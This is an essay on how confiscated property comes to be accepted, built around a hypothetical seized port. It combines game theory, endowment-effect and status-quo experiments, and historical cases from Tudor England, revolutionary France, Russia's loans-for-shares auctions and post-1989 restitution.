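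The 592 is a share of arbitrary settings, so it can't predict what happens in real species, let alone in ports. But the model also shows how possession can become a sign of strength. In one comparison, newcomers challenged about 40% of the owners they met when all animals fought equally well, but only about 23% when strong animals always beat weak ones, because the strong had accumulated as owners. Outsiders may reasonably guess that the faction is hard to beat if it has held the docks for thirty years.

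People can also choose a rule because it is the one that comes to mind. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that property rests on convention, and compared it to two people rowing a boat. The Pomona College course notes *Philosophy 33* put the example in a payoff table, in which rowing together is best for both and rowing alone is worst. Once both are rowing, neither wants to stop, so they need no promise or policeman to keep them rowing.

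People could divide up possessions in countless ways, whereas rowers have only one sensible way to cooperate. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, Hume rejected giving each thing to whoever would use it best, because people would never stop arguing about who that was. He suspected that the rules come mainly from the imagination. If a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrelled over bottles of Rhenish, Burgundy and port, an umpire would naturally give each the wine of his own country. Similarly, people founding a society would let everyone keep what they already had, because the mind moves easily from a person's possession of a thing to their ownership of it.

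Hume did not want that rule to last, because if it were applied constantly, he wrote, it would rule out restitution and reward every injustice. In an established society he gave more weight to first possession, unless the present possession had been long and uninterrupted. He thought time also weakens the older claim, so that a title that is clear today will seem doubtful in fifty years, even if somebody can still prove the facts behind it. At the port, people would gradually find the harbour authority's claim less convincing and the faction's more so.

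The economist Thomas Schelling later called such conspicuous solutions focal points. Each person picks the option that stands out because they expect others to pick it too. Focal points fail when two options stand out equally. Hume tells of two Greek colonies that each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The slower runner threw his spear into the gates before the other could reach them, and Hume thought nobody could decide which colony owned the city.

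In *Spontaneous Order*, an account of conventions, the British economist Sugden (1989) observes that British drivers break many traffic laws, including the one against drunken driving, but nearly always keep left, mainly because they expect other drivers to do so. Crawford (2022) quotes Sugden's general lesson that "a society can be ordered without anyone ordering it". Conventions also spread by analogy. Collins, in *Spontaneous order*, reproduces a passage in which a driver facing a narrow bridge for the first time correctly guesses from "first come, first served" that whoever is nearer goes first.

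A weakness of this approach is that almost any rule can look obvious after people have adopted it. Hume admitted that he could not prove whether imagination or public usefulness had done more. Experiments can help here. For *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020) ran the Hawk-Dove game in the laboratory.

### Many opponents, none of whom wants to go first

In the models so far, challengers act alone, but the faction faces hundreds of merchants who would all be better off without it. *The Evolution of Property Rights* (Krier, 2008) distinguishes cooperation, in which people work together towards a shared purpose, from convergence, in which they arrive at the same convention without planning to. The merchants can come to recognise the faction's control through convergence alone, but removing the faction would take cooperation, which is harder.

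Suppose there are 200 merchants, and the faction would have to leave if 120 of them refused to pay its dues. Every merchant would then be 10 better off, including those who kept paying. Refusing costs a merchant 1 in lost trade if the boycott works, and 30 in confiscated cargo if it fails. One merchant's decision changes the result only if exactly 119 others refuse. Otherwise, refusing costs 1 or 30 and achieves nothing. The merchants face a collective action problem because together they could gain 2,000 at a cost of no more than 200, but each has good reason to leave the refusing to others.

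The harbour authority could try to solve this problem by promising a lease worth 6, once it is restored, to every merchant who refused to pay the faction. If we ignore the small chance that a single merchant's refusal decides the outcome, a merchant now gains 5 by joining a boycott that works and loses 30 by joining one that fails. Joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 30/35, or about 86%. If all the merchants believe the chance is that high, they all refuse and the faction leaves. If they detest the faction just as much but all think the chance is 50%, they all pay, the faction stays, and each takes the others' payments as proof that the boycott would have failed.

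The outcome in which everyone pays is easier to fall into, since a merchant who has no idea what the others will do should pay. It also becomes easier to sustain over time, because new merchants see everybody paying and do the same, and eventually few of them think of payment as a decision. Hume noticed this about governments, which most people obey without asking how they began.

When people's beliefs depend on what they think others believe, those beliefs can also change all at once. When Gorbachev withdrew the threat of Soviet intervention, people in Eastern Europe knew that others had heard the news too. Similarly, if a fleet protecting the faction left the port in daylight, every merchant could see the others watching it leave.

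## Experiments on owners and on people who live with an imposed arrangement

In the models of refusal, the faction put the same value on the port whether it was buying or selling, but people in experiments often ask more for a thing they own than they would have paid to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect. A faction that felt this way about a port might refuse an offer that it trusted completely, even if the offer was worth more than the port earned.

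Psychologists have also studied people like the merchants and townspeople, who never owned the port and have to live with whoever does. Such people tend to rate an arrangement more favourably once they learn that it already exists, that it is old, or that nobody can stop it.

### What owners ask and what buyers offer

In the best-known experiments, reported in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class and let the other half buy them. They assigned the mugs at random, so the two halves should have valued them equally on average, and about half the mugs should have changed hands.

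In one version, 59 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada marked whether they would trade a mug at each price from $0 to $9.50. The experimenters then drew the price at random, so a seller who overstated her price gained nothing and might miss a sale she wanted. The median owner wanted $5.75 and the median buyer would pay $2.25. The students traded six mugs, compared with an expected 14.5.

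The students had just used the same rules to trade tokens with a stated cash value and made 29 of the 31 expected trades, so it is unlikely that they misread the form or haggled out of habit. In a class at Cornell, students traded mugs over four rounds and made only about a fifth of the expected trades, with no sign of improvement with practice.

Two further experiments added a third group, the choosers, who did not own a mug and chose, at each price, between a mug and that amount of money. Choosers and sellers had the same options, since both went home with either a mug or the money.

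| Students | Sellers' median | Choosers' median | Buyers' median | Trades made (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 at Simon Fraser | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 | 3 (12.5) |
| 117 at British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | 1 (19) |

Sellers wanted at least twice as much as choosers, so most of the gap came from reluctance to give the mug up. If the same holds at the port, the faction might have accepted a modest sum to stay away but might now want far more to leave.

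Kahneman and his co-authors explained this by loss aversion, the idea that a loss weighs more heavily than a gain of the same size, by a factor usually written λ. If a mug is worth G to someone who doesn't own one, and money has a constant value, an owner should ask λG and a buyer should pay G/λ. With λ = 2 and the British Columbia choosers' value of $3.50, owners should ask $7.00 and buyers should pay $1.75, which is close to what they did. The other class fits less well, because buyers there should have offered $1.56 but offered $2.87.

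*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and got an average of 1.955. A smaller set of 19 studies gave 1.31. The port was worth 1,000 to the faction and 1,300 to the government, so even the lower figure could matter. With λ at 1.31, the faction would ask 1,310, and the sale would fail despite a perfectly reliable guarantor.

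That calculation assumes the faction feels about the port as the students felt about their mugs, and it may not. Kahneman and his co-authors expected no endowment effect for goods that people hold only to resell, so a faction that sees the docks purely as income might give them up as readily as the students gave up tokens. Members who grew up on the docks are more likely to resemble the mug owners. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein (1998), in *The Effect of Ownership History on the Valuation of Objects*, found that people valued an object more the longer they had owned it, and that people who had lost an object also valued it more for having owned it. If the same happens over decades, both sides at the port start out with inflated prices, but the experiments tested ownership only within a laboratory session.

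The bargaining experiment in the 1990 paper is the closest to the port case, because it has two parties and one indivisible prize. It tested the Coase theorem, which holds that when people can bargain at no cost, a resource should end up with the same owner whoever had it first. Thirty-five pairs of students played a simple game for a bar of Swiss chocolate, which went to the winner in each pair. The pairs then bargained over a ticket worth $2 more to one partner than to the other, and 29 of them agreed on a price. Only seven pairs went on to trade the chocolate, against an expected 17.5, although the would-be buyers had spare cash from selling the tickets.

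### Whether the gap survives better experiments

Some critics suspected that inexperience caused the endowment effect. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. Dealers swapped a little under half the time, about the rate expected by chance, and ordinary visitors less than a quarter of the time. In a later experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, the effect was weaker only among people who made eleven or more trades a month in the card market. Factions don't trade ports nearly that often, so experience is unlikely to rid them of the endowment effect if they have it.

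Plott and Zeiler (2005) made a more damaging criticism in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*. They suspected that people misunderstood how the experiments set prices. When they combined the precautions that earlier researchers had used separately, including anonymity and long training on the random-price procedure, the gap for mugs disappeared.

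The same study had also used lotteries, but the 2005 paper did not include those results. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) reported that the lottery data showed a significant and persistent gap under the same procedures that had removed it for mugs. They ran new sessions and again found a gap for lotteries but not for mugs. In their 2011 reply, Plott and Zeiler limited their argument to consumer goods, saying that experimenters could turn the gap on and off for these goods by changing the procedure.

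Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, then failed to reproduce the mug result itself. They followed the training procedure and still found a gap for mugs, even among people who had never picked an option that was worse whatever happened in the paid practice rounds, and so presumably understood the task. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists this as the only replication of Plott and Zeiler and marks it "failed". A fairer count is one success and one failure, because Isoni and his co-authors had reproduced the mug result in sessions that the atlas omits.

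Newer evidence mostly favours a gap of some kind. Kurt, Livingston and Young (2025) have been repeating the 1990 mug experiment in classes at Bentley University in Massachusetts. Each class is deliberately too small to settle anything alone, because the researchers want to test ways of combining weak studies. Their first five replications together pointed to an effect of about 0.61 standard deviations, a moderate one, though this was a preliminary figure with more sessions to come. On the other side, Bryan, Grant and colleagues, in *Blue Porches*, found no evidence of an endowment effect in children out trick-or-treating at Halloween. (Children may be more experienced traders of sweets than most students are of mugs.)

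The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023), 4,000 American adults named prices for buying and selling lottery tickets with real money at stake. The gap appeared in every sample and every subgroup, which is better evidence than results from a few classes of economics students. But if loss aversion caused both the gap and the dislike of risky losses, the people who disliked risky losses most should have had the widest gaps, and they did not. The paper acknowledges that two earlier studies had found such a link, one in a highly selected group of students and the other in a German sample from outside universities. A later study of a representative German sample did not find it.

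The price people would charge for a ticket was also almost unrelated to the price they would pay for one. This suggests that a government could not reliably estimate the faction's price for giving up the port from what the faction once spent on getting it.

One theory consistent with these results is that people are unsure what a thing is worth and err on the safe side. Suppose both parties think the port is worth somewhere between 800 and 1,500. The faction won't sell below 1,500 in case the port is worth that much, and the government won't pay above 800 in case it is worth only that. This gap could arise even if neither side were loss averse. An independent valuation or the sale of a similar port could then help them agree on a price, but would do little if the cause were the faction's loss aversion. Ports rarely come up for sale, so the range of plausible values is probably wide.

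It is also unclear whether the gap grows or shrinks with the stakes. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*, points out that a fixed λ gives no reason for the gap to disappear in larger transactions. The paper offers a theory in which λ moves towards 1 as a transaction becomes familiar, large or market-like. The sale of a port is very large but hardly familiar, so the theory's predictions for it conflict. The paper also has no new data to test the theory.

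Averages also hide people who weigh gains more heavily than losses. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes*, an exchange experiment with 607 people and a preregistered replication with 417 more, treats this attitude as a real trait and not a mistake. Experimenters hand out mugs at random, but people who seize a port have already chosen a dangerous gamble that most would refuse. They may be unusually willing to gamble again, whether by selling or by fighting on.

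### Property that people earned, or could steal

In the experiments described so far, all the owners acquired their mugs legitimately. Someone who had knowingly taken a mug from another student would resemble the faction more closely, but few experiments use this design.

Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1994), in *Source Dependence in the Valuation of Objects*, varied how people got the object. Those who received a mug for doing well at a task valued it more than those who got it by luck or for doing badly. A faction that knows it stole the port might therefore be less attached to it than a rightful owner would be. But factions seldom describe themselves as thieves. If members think of the seizure as a victory that cost them friends, they may feel they earned the docks more than any harbour official did, and the experiment would then predict that they would demand a higher price to give them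 up.

Theft does occur in some laboratory economies. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, let people produce goods in a virtual village, trade them, talk to one another and take what they liked from their neighbours, with no authority to stop them. Property depended on the villagers agreeing to leave each other's goods alone, which some groups failed to do. The experiment is more informative about how respect for possession starts than about the port, where one side took everything at once and then wanted the taking to stop.

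Illegitimacy may affect claimants more than holders. When surveys ask how much money people would accept for the loss of a public good, such as clear air, the answers are extraordinarily high. Kahneman and his co-authors suggest that this is partly because the deal itself seems improper. A government asked to sell its claim to the port might likewise turn down more than the port could ever earn, because accepting would mean agreeing that the faction could buy what it had stolen.

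### Preferring what already exists

The nearest experiments on people like a merchant at the port, who is not selling anything, concern status quo bias, a preference for whatever option is already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, asked people to imagine, for example, that they had inherited money and had to invest it. People told that much of the inheritance was already in a particular investment chose that investment more often than people told it came as cash. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, ran a preregistered replication and found the bias in three of the four scenarios they retested, but not in a choice of car colour.

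These people could have changed the investment by ticking a different box, but the merchant has no such option, so his inaction is weak evidence of a preference. Experiments that ask people for an opinion without offering them a choice are more useful here. In *The Existence Bias* (2009), Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall found that people judged an arrangement to be better merely because it already existed. In *Longer Is Better* (2010), the same three psychologists varied only how long something was said to have existed. People thought better of acupuncture when they read that it had a longer history, and they preferred the taste of the same chocolate when they believed it had been on sale since 1937 rather than 2003.

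Age can be a fair clue to the quality of a treatment or a chocolate, because bad ones tend to disappear, but it is a worse clue at the port, where the faction has survived with the help of guns. People may rely on age anyway, and one experiment suggests that they do so even when judging practices many of them consider wrong. Crandall, Eidelman and colleagues (2009), in *Status Quo Framing Increases Support for Torture*, told some American adults that the use of torture in interrogations was new, and others that it had gone on for more than 40 years. The second group was more supportive. Of the experiments on onlookers described here, this is the closest to an illegitimate holding, because a long record of torture gives nobody a right to continue it.

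But the respondents were judging something that happened to strangers, and they learned about all 40 years in a single sentence. A dockworker who has lived under the faction for thirty years also has thirty years of grievances to draw on. Surveys in places where somebody really did seize control would have to test whether people like him still view that control more favourably the longer it lasts.

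### Accepting what nobody can stop

People may also come to see an arrangement more favourably before it begins, if they expect it. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) gave 288 people different accounts of who was likely to win the American presidential election of 2000, then questioned them shortly before the vote. Partisans viewed a win by the other side's candidate more favourably when it seemed more likely. Psychologists call it rationalisation when people change their opinion of a situation to make it easier to live with.

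People seem more likely to accept a restriction when it is certain. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told people about a plan to lower speed limits. Those who read that the change was definite favoured it more than a comparison group did. Those who read that it would probably happen, but might not, favoured it less than the comparison group and cared more about the freedom they stood to lose.

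This gives the government a reason to maintain its claim to the port even when it cannot enforce it. If townspeople believe the faction might still have to leave, they may keep resenting it, but if the government signs the port away, they may start finding good things to say about the faction. Entrenchment can also normalise the faction's control without anyone defending it, as long as people believe the faction is staying. But a speed limit is a small thing to resent, and people whose relatives died in the seizure may not soften, however permanent the faction's control looks.

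Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, measured people's attitudes just before and just after three real changes took effect. People had known for some time that each change was coming, so news of the decision could not easily explain any shift in attitudes on the day it took effect.

The first change was a ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property in San Francisco. Residents viewed the ban more favourably just after it took effect than just before, although they had hardly had time to experience its effects.

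The second was a ban on smoking in certain places in Ontario, including restaurant patios. Laurin asked smokers how much of their past smoking had been in those places. Their estimate was about 15% before the ban and about 8% afterwards. The past had not changed, so smokers seem to have remembered the ban as less of a loss than they had expected it to be. This kind of forgetting would be very useful to a holder, since merchants who came to remember the old harbour authority as having done little for them would have less to hold against the faction.

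The third was Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Americans viewed his presidency more positively in the days after he took office than in the days before, even if they thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. This makes it harder to attribute the change to a good speech.

These are the best studies of normalisation in this literature, because the arrangements were real and people had to live under them. They still have no comparison group, such as a city similar to San Francisco where the ban was postponed at the last minute, so something else that happened in the same few days could have contributed. The effects may also fade. Trump's approval rating was lower at the end of 2017 than at the start of his term, so the early goodwill did not keep growing. All three changes were also lawful. An American who disliked Trump could still think that he had won under the rules, whereas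 a townsman at the port has no such reason to accept his situation. Whether people come to accept coups over the years is a separate question that requires records of actual coups.

### Whether the losers defend the system

Jost and Banaji (1994) proposed a broader explanation in *The Role of Stereotyping in System-Justification and the Production of False Consciousness*. According to system justification theory, people want to think well of the social order they live in, as well as of themselves and their own group. These wishes agree for people at the top but conflict for people at the bottom. Jost and Banaji argued that the wish to justify the system is sometimes stronger, so that a disadvantaged group accepts unflattering stereotypes about itself. At the port, this would mean dockworkers telling each other that people like them could never have run a harbour.

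Van der Toorn, Tyler and Jost (2011) later found, in *More Than Fair*, that the more people depended on an authority for things they wanted, the more legitimate they thought it was. By that account, the faction's licences and jobs buy support and also lead those who receive them to believe that the faction ought to be in charge.

Large surveys do not support the boldest version of the theory, in which the worst-off may defend the system most because they would otherwise have to admit that they are suffering for nothing. In *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?*, Brandt (2013) used American and international surveys with 151,794 respondents in all. The average relation between low status and seeing the system as legitimate was usually either close to zero or the reverse of the prediction. In *Subjective Status and Perceived Legitimacy Across Countries*, Brandt and colleagues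 (2020) collected data from 12,788 people in 30 countries and found that those with higher status generally saw the system as more legitimate. They tested eight conditions that might have reversed this pattern, and none did.

So the faction's strongest supporters are probably the people who benefit from it, as one would expect. The surveys are consistent with a weaker claim, that many people who do badly under the arrangement support it anyway. Their support needs explaining, but the explanation may not require a special motive.

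Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears (2018) offer other reasons in *Addressing Evidential and Theoretical Inconsistencies in System-Justification Theory With a Social Identity Model of System Attitudes*. Disadvantaged people may identify with the larger group that the system represents, as poor citizens can be proud of their country. They may hope that their own group will rise within the system if it stays stable. Or they may only be acknowledging how things are. Jost has defended the theory against these criticisms, and the two sides disagree about whether people have any motive for supporting the system beyond ordinary self-interest and group loyalty.

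If the faction fell, dockworkers' reactions would depend on why they had supported it. Those who had hoped for promotion would want to know what the new management was offering. Those who were proud of it as a local company might resent outsiders for years. But those who only wanted to think well of whatever order they lived under would have no particular loyalty to the faction. If Laurin's results are any guide, some of them would begin to see merits in the harbour authority within days of its return.

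## Case histories of confiscated property

Historical cases show what happened to seized property over decades, but the best-known ones are a biased sample. English abbey land and French church land are famous largely because the buyers kept them, and historians seldom write much about seizures that were reversed within a year. The cases of East Germany and Czechoslovakia partly offset this bias, because after 1989 both countries returned a good deal of property that communist governments had taken.

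### English monastic land

Henry VIII's government closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land. The Crown could have lived on the rents, but it needed money for war and sold much of the land. Buyers commonly paid about twenty times the yearly rent, an ordinary price at the time. By Henry's death in 1547, the Crown had parted with roughly two-thirds of the land.

Mary I, a Catholic, came to the throne in 1553 wanting to bring England back under the Pope and to give the Church its land back. She could not have both, because reunion needed an act of Parliament and many members owned abbey land. *History of England, Part II* blames the long delay in reunion on love of money, not religious principle. According to Froude's *History of England*, neither the Lords nor the Commons would consider the Pope's supremacy until he gave up any intention of disturbing the new owners.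 Froude plainly disliked the papacy, but Catholic accounts largely agree with his.

The Pope's envoy, Cardinal Pole, eventually agreed that Rome would not approve of the confiscations but would not insist on getting the land back. Pole addressed Parliament on 28 November 1554, and the next day it petitioned for reunion with Rome, with two members refusing to sign. On the 30th, members of both houses knelt before him for absolution. The act that followed abolished the laws passed against the papacy since 1529, undoing the break with Rome that had made the monastery closures possible. According to Wikipedia's *Second Statute of Repeal*, the landed classes supported the act because it let them keep their monastic land.

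Mary I returned the church property that the Crown still held. *History of the Catholic Church* calls this a good example to the "lay usurpers", but they do not seem to have followed it, even though some were good Catholics. Sir William Petre, one of Mary's secretaries, obtained a papal bull confirming his purchases. He would have had little reason to seek one if everyone had agreed that the property was his, so the buyers of 1554 were probably entrenched well before their ownership seemed normal.

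### French church and émigré land

The French revolutionaries took over the Church's property in November 1789 and began auctioning it the following year. Within about five years they had transferred 6% of the country's land and more than 170,000 buildings to secular owners. From 1792 they also confiscated and sold the estates of émigrés, the nobles and others who had fled abroad. Several hundred thousand people bought some of the confiscated property.

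Napoleon settled with the Church in 1801. The Pope promised not to disturb the buyers of Church land, much as Pole had done, and the French state agreed to pay the clergy. The state treated the émigrés more haphazardly, because many who returned could recover only what it had not yet sold. In 1806 Napoleon complained to his council of state that this was among the Revolution's most unjust effects. One émigré starved because the state had sold all his property, while another recovered a fortune because the government still held his.

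When the Bourbon monarchy returned in 1814, the émigrés, who were among its most loyal supporters, expected their land back. The new king, Louis XVIII, instead protected the people who had bought it. His constitution, the Charter of 1814, declared all property inviolable, including the "national" property sold in the Revolution. He could hardly govern France against several hundred thousand landowners and their families. A law passed that December returned unsold estates to their former owners.

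The guarantee did not reassure everyone. Historians cite peasants' fear of losing their land as one reason many of them welcomed Napoleon back in 1815. Supporters of compensation later argued that former émigré land still sold at a discount, which would mean that buyers doubted the title despite the king's guarantee.

The compensation law is dated 27 April 1825, eleven years after the Charter (*Law on compensation for the émigrés and victims of the Terror*, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity online archive). It offered former owners a total of up to 30 million francs a year in new 3% government bonds. At 3%, that income corresponds to a face value of one billion francs, the *milliard* in the title of Rietsch's (2008) study of the bond's origins, *Le "Milliard des émigrés" et la création de la rente 3%*. The émigrés could sell the bonds, and the new owners of their former land paid towards them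 only as taxpayers.

Ministers had promised that the law would calm the nation, but the debate reopened the whole quarrel over the Revolution. Some supporters hoped the law would restore the buyers' social standing and ease their consciences. A critic replied that it could do this only partly unless the clergy received compensation too. The buyers' reputation had apparently still not recovered after some thirty years of possession.

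The sales did bring some economic benefits. Finley, Franck and Johnson (2021), in *The Effects of Land Redistribution*, found that districts where the Revolution had redistributed more land had more productive farms in 1841 and 1852 and more investment in irrigation. They attribute the higher productivity to greater inequality in landholding, which the auctions had caused. They report that this advantage faded over the century as other districts gradually overcame the obstacles to reallocating land that feudal law had left behind. Because those districts later reallocated land too, the early advantage gives little support to the idea that France would have been permanently poorer if the original buyers had lost their land.

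### Russia's loans-for-shares auctions

In 1995 the Russian government was short of money, and parliament had banned it from privatising oil companies. The government borrowed about $800 million from a few banks and companies and handed over shares in 12 state-owned firms as security. If it did not repay by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. It did not repay, and the lenders sold the shares, usually to themselves.

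Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, compared what the state received with the market value of the shares in October 1995.

| Company | Stake | Paid to the state ($m) | Market value ($m) | Discount | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | 45% | 159.8 | 290.5 | 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank |
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | 230.2 | 263.6 | 13% | Vladimir Potanin's bank |
| Sibneft | 51% | 107.3 | 128.1 | 16% | Boris Berezovsky |
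| Surgutneftegaz | 40% | 88.3 | 288.3 | 69% | The company's own pension fund |
| LUKoil | 5% | 41.0 | 383.0 | 89% | The company's managers |

The auctions were competitive in name only. The Surgutneftegaz sale was held in a remote Siberian town, and the local airport closed that day. Potanin's bank both organised the Norilsk auction and won it, though a rival had bid nearly twice as much, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, ran the sale of Yukos, and a company it backed took 78% of the firm in two combined auctions for $309.1 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Banks Buy Control of 2 Leading Oil Firms*. The Moscow Times also reported, in *Auctions End on Contentious Note*, that three rival banks called the Yukos sale rigged and that the government barred foreigners from bidding for Sibneft.

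Treisman accepts that the sales looked corrupt but thinks the prices were less scandalous than is usually claimed. State companies in ten other emerging markets sold shares at an average discount of about 34%. Yukos had debts that Khodorkovsky put at $3 billion, and most people expected the Communist candidate to win the presidency in June 1996 and cancel the deals. The discounts in the table also leave out a condition that the winner of Surgutneftegaz pay off $227 million of the company's tax arrears. These are fair points about the price, but they do not address the complaint that other people were willing to pay more and never got the chance.

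The timetable gave the lenders a stake in President Boris Yeltsin's re-election, because they could sell the shares only after the vote. Treisman doubts this gained Yeltsin much support, since tycoons who had won nothing at the auctions backed him too. It is harder to explain why the government didn't repay the loans after Yeltsin won and resell the shares, some of which had risen considerably in value. Treisman guesses that officials were busy keeping a very sick president alive and did not want a fight with the lenders.

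The new owners forced out minority shareholders by both fair and unfair means, then invested heavily. Between 1998 and 2003, yearly spending on exploration and production at Yukos and Sibneft rose by about 140%. From 1999 to 2003, the oil companies sold to outside businessmen raised output by 62%, compared with 46% at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz and 15% at three firms the state kept. However, rising oil prices helped all of them, and the companies had not been assigned to owners at random.

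In July 2000 the new president, Vladimir Putin, met leading businessmen in the Kremlin. By most accounts, they reached an understanding that he would leave the privatisations alone as long as they stayed out of politics. Nobody published any terms and no court could have enforced them, so the owners faced the same commitment problem as the faction at the port.

Khodorkovsky kept funding opposition parties, and police arrested him in October 2003. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2006) put his wealth at $24.4 billion. The state then broke up Yukos, and the state oil company Rosneft ended up with its main production unit at a discount of more than 60%, according to *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (The Moscow Times, 2026). Roman Abramovich, who by then owned Sibneft, had stayed on good terms with the Kremlin,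 and in 2005 he sold the company to state-controlled Gazprom for about $13 billion. Both men's holdings traced back to the same 1995 auctions, so the auctions alone cannot explain why Khodorkovsky went to prison while Abramovich was paid for his company.

In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay the former shareholders of Yukos $50 billion. With interest, the debt now exceeds $65 billion. Russia argued in an English court that the privatisation of Yukos had been corrupt, although the Russian government had itself put the company up for sale. The judge dismissed Russia's objections in March 2026, except on legal costs. Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* quotes his remark that such litigation "is not a moral beauty contest". By then the shareholders had recovered about $1.9 million, or 0.003% of the debt, mostly by selling vodka trademarks.

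The shareholders may wait a long time for the rest. Russia appealed, and in October 2026 the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million in security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Simson 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). The following month an American court paused the shareholders' case there (Dreid 2026, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*).

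Since 2022 Russian prosecutors have targeted many other owners. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega, in *Русия национализира над 800 компании*, cites a count by Novaya Gazeta Europe of 411 companies seized in three years, with assets of 2.6 trillion roubles, many times the value of the assets transferred in loans for shares. Some of the largest seized companies went to people close to Putin. Courts often ignored the time limit on claims over privatisations 15 to 30 years old, according to Meduza's *Правительство одобрило 10-летний срок давности по делам о приватизации* (2026).

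In June 2026 Putin signed a law that bars claims over faulty privatisations ten years after the property left public hands. Its stated purpose, quoted in Interfax's *Президент РФ подписал закон о 10-летнем сроке давности по делам о приватизации*, is to reassure people who have invested in their companies for years even if the original sale broke some rules. But the law exempts lawsuits that allege corruption or extremism, so prosecutors can still pursue an owner from 1995 by alleging either one.

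### Restitution after 1989

On 15 June 1990, less than four months before unification, the two German governments agreed that former owners of East German property should get it back where possible, and receive money only where it wasn't. *Unification and Property Issues* (German History in Documents and Images, 1990) describes this principle as "restitution before compensation".

The exceptions were large. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that former owners could not recover land now occupied by apartment blocks, shops or public buildings, and that West Germans had claimed luxury hotels and part of Alexanderplatz, the main square of East Berlin. The law also protected people who had in good faith acquired rights to use a property. Unsettled claims were soon depressing the property market, so the authorities began to favour buyers who promised investment or jobs. In those cases, the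 former owner received the proceeds of the sale, or the market value if that was higher.

The biggest exclusion covered everything expropriated in the Soviet occupation zone between 1945 and 1949, including the great estates. According to the summary in German History in Documents and Images, the Constitutional Court upheld the exclusion in April 1991 because the Soviet Union had demanded that those seizures stand. Mikhail Gorbachev later denied that he had made this a condition. A 1994 law provided payments for these losses, according to the German Lost Art Foundation.

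Czechoslovakia's main restitution laws of 1991 covered property taken after 25 February 1948, the day the communists seized power. An earlier date would have allowed claims by the roughly three million Sudeten Germans whom Czechoslovakia had expelled and dispossessed after the war. The 1948 cutoff also excluded Jewish families, because the Nazis had taken most Jewish property years before the communists took it again. *Land Restitution in Czechoslovakia and the Czech Republic after 1990* (2024), a survey of the legislation, counts only two laws that covered earlier confiscations.

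When the Czech government later moved to return Jewish property, the Sudeten Germans pressed their own claims, as its critics had feared. A spokesman told The Independent that if the state could return what was taken from Jews as early as 1938, it would have to accept German claims too. The law that parliament eventually passed returned property still held by the state or by towns. Claimants whose property had since been privatised received money instead, as JTA reported in *Czech Parliament Passes Legislation to Return Property Confiscated in WWII*. The law did not cover farmland or forests.

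Private holders could also refuse to return property under the 1991 law. The dispute in *Polacek and Polackova v. the Czech Republic*, a human-rights case, began in September 1991, when a couple asked a man identified as J.H. to return their property. He replied a month later that he had not acquired it unlawfully or through any unlawful advantage, and that they did not meet the law's conditions.

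### Who kept the property, and why

| | England | France | Russia | East Germany and Czechoslovakia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New owners | Over a thousand buyers | Several hundred thousand | A handful | Mainly the state, with some private holders |
| Resale to outsiders | Most of the land by 1554 | Nearly all, by auction | Little at first, since lenders sold to themselves | Limited before 1989 |
| Investment by new owners | Some turned abbeys into houses | More irrigation in affected districts | Heavy, especially after 1998 | New buildings often barred return |
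| Did the claimants need the holders? | Yes, for votes in Parliament | Yes, to keep the restored king in power | Yeltsin perhaps in 1996, Putin much less | Little, since the regimes had fallen |
| Compensation instead of return | None to the Church for its land | Bonds for émigrés, state pay for clergy | $50 billion award, almost all unpaid | Money in many excluded cases |

Resale to third parties seems to have made the confiscation much harder to reverse. The Crown took the abbeys, sold the land at the market price of twenty years' rent, and spent the money. Returning the land would have meant either refunding the buyers, which the Crown could not afford, or making them bear a loss for something the Crown had done. The buyers knew where the land came from, so they were not innocent in the way that someone deceived into buying stolen goods is, but they still had a stronger case for keeping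 it than Henry did. Each sale also gave another family a reason to oppose returning the land.

In Russia there were few such buyers at first, and the owners have been insecure ever since. This fits the idea that such buyers make ownership more secure, but Yukos had outside shareholders by 2003 and they did not save it. The small number of owners may matter more. The state could target Khodorkovsky alone while the others had good reason to keep quiet, as the merchants at the port did, whereas Mary would have had to take on most of her Parliament at once. The cases can't separate these explanations, because England and France had many buyers, most of whom had no part in the seizure, and also had claimants who needed the buyers' support.

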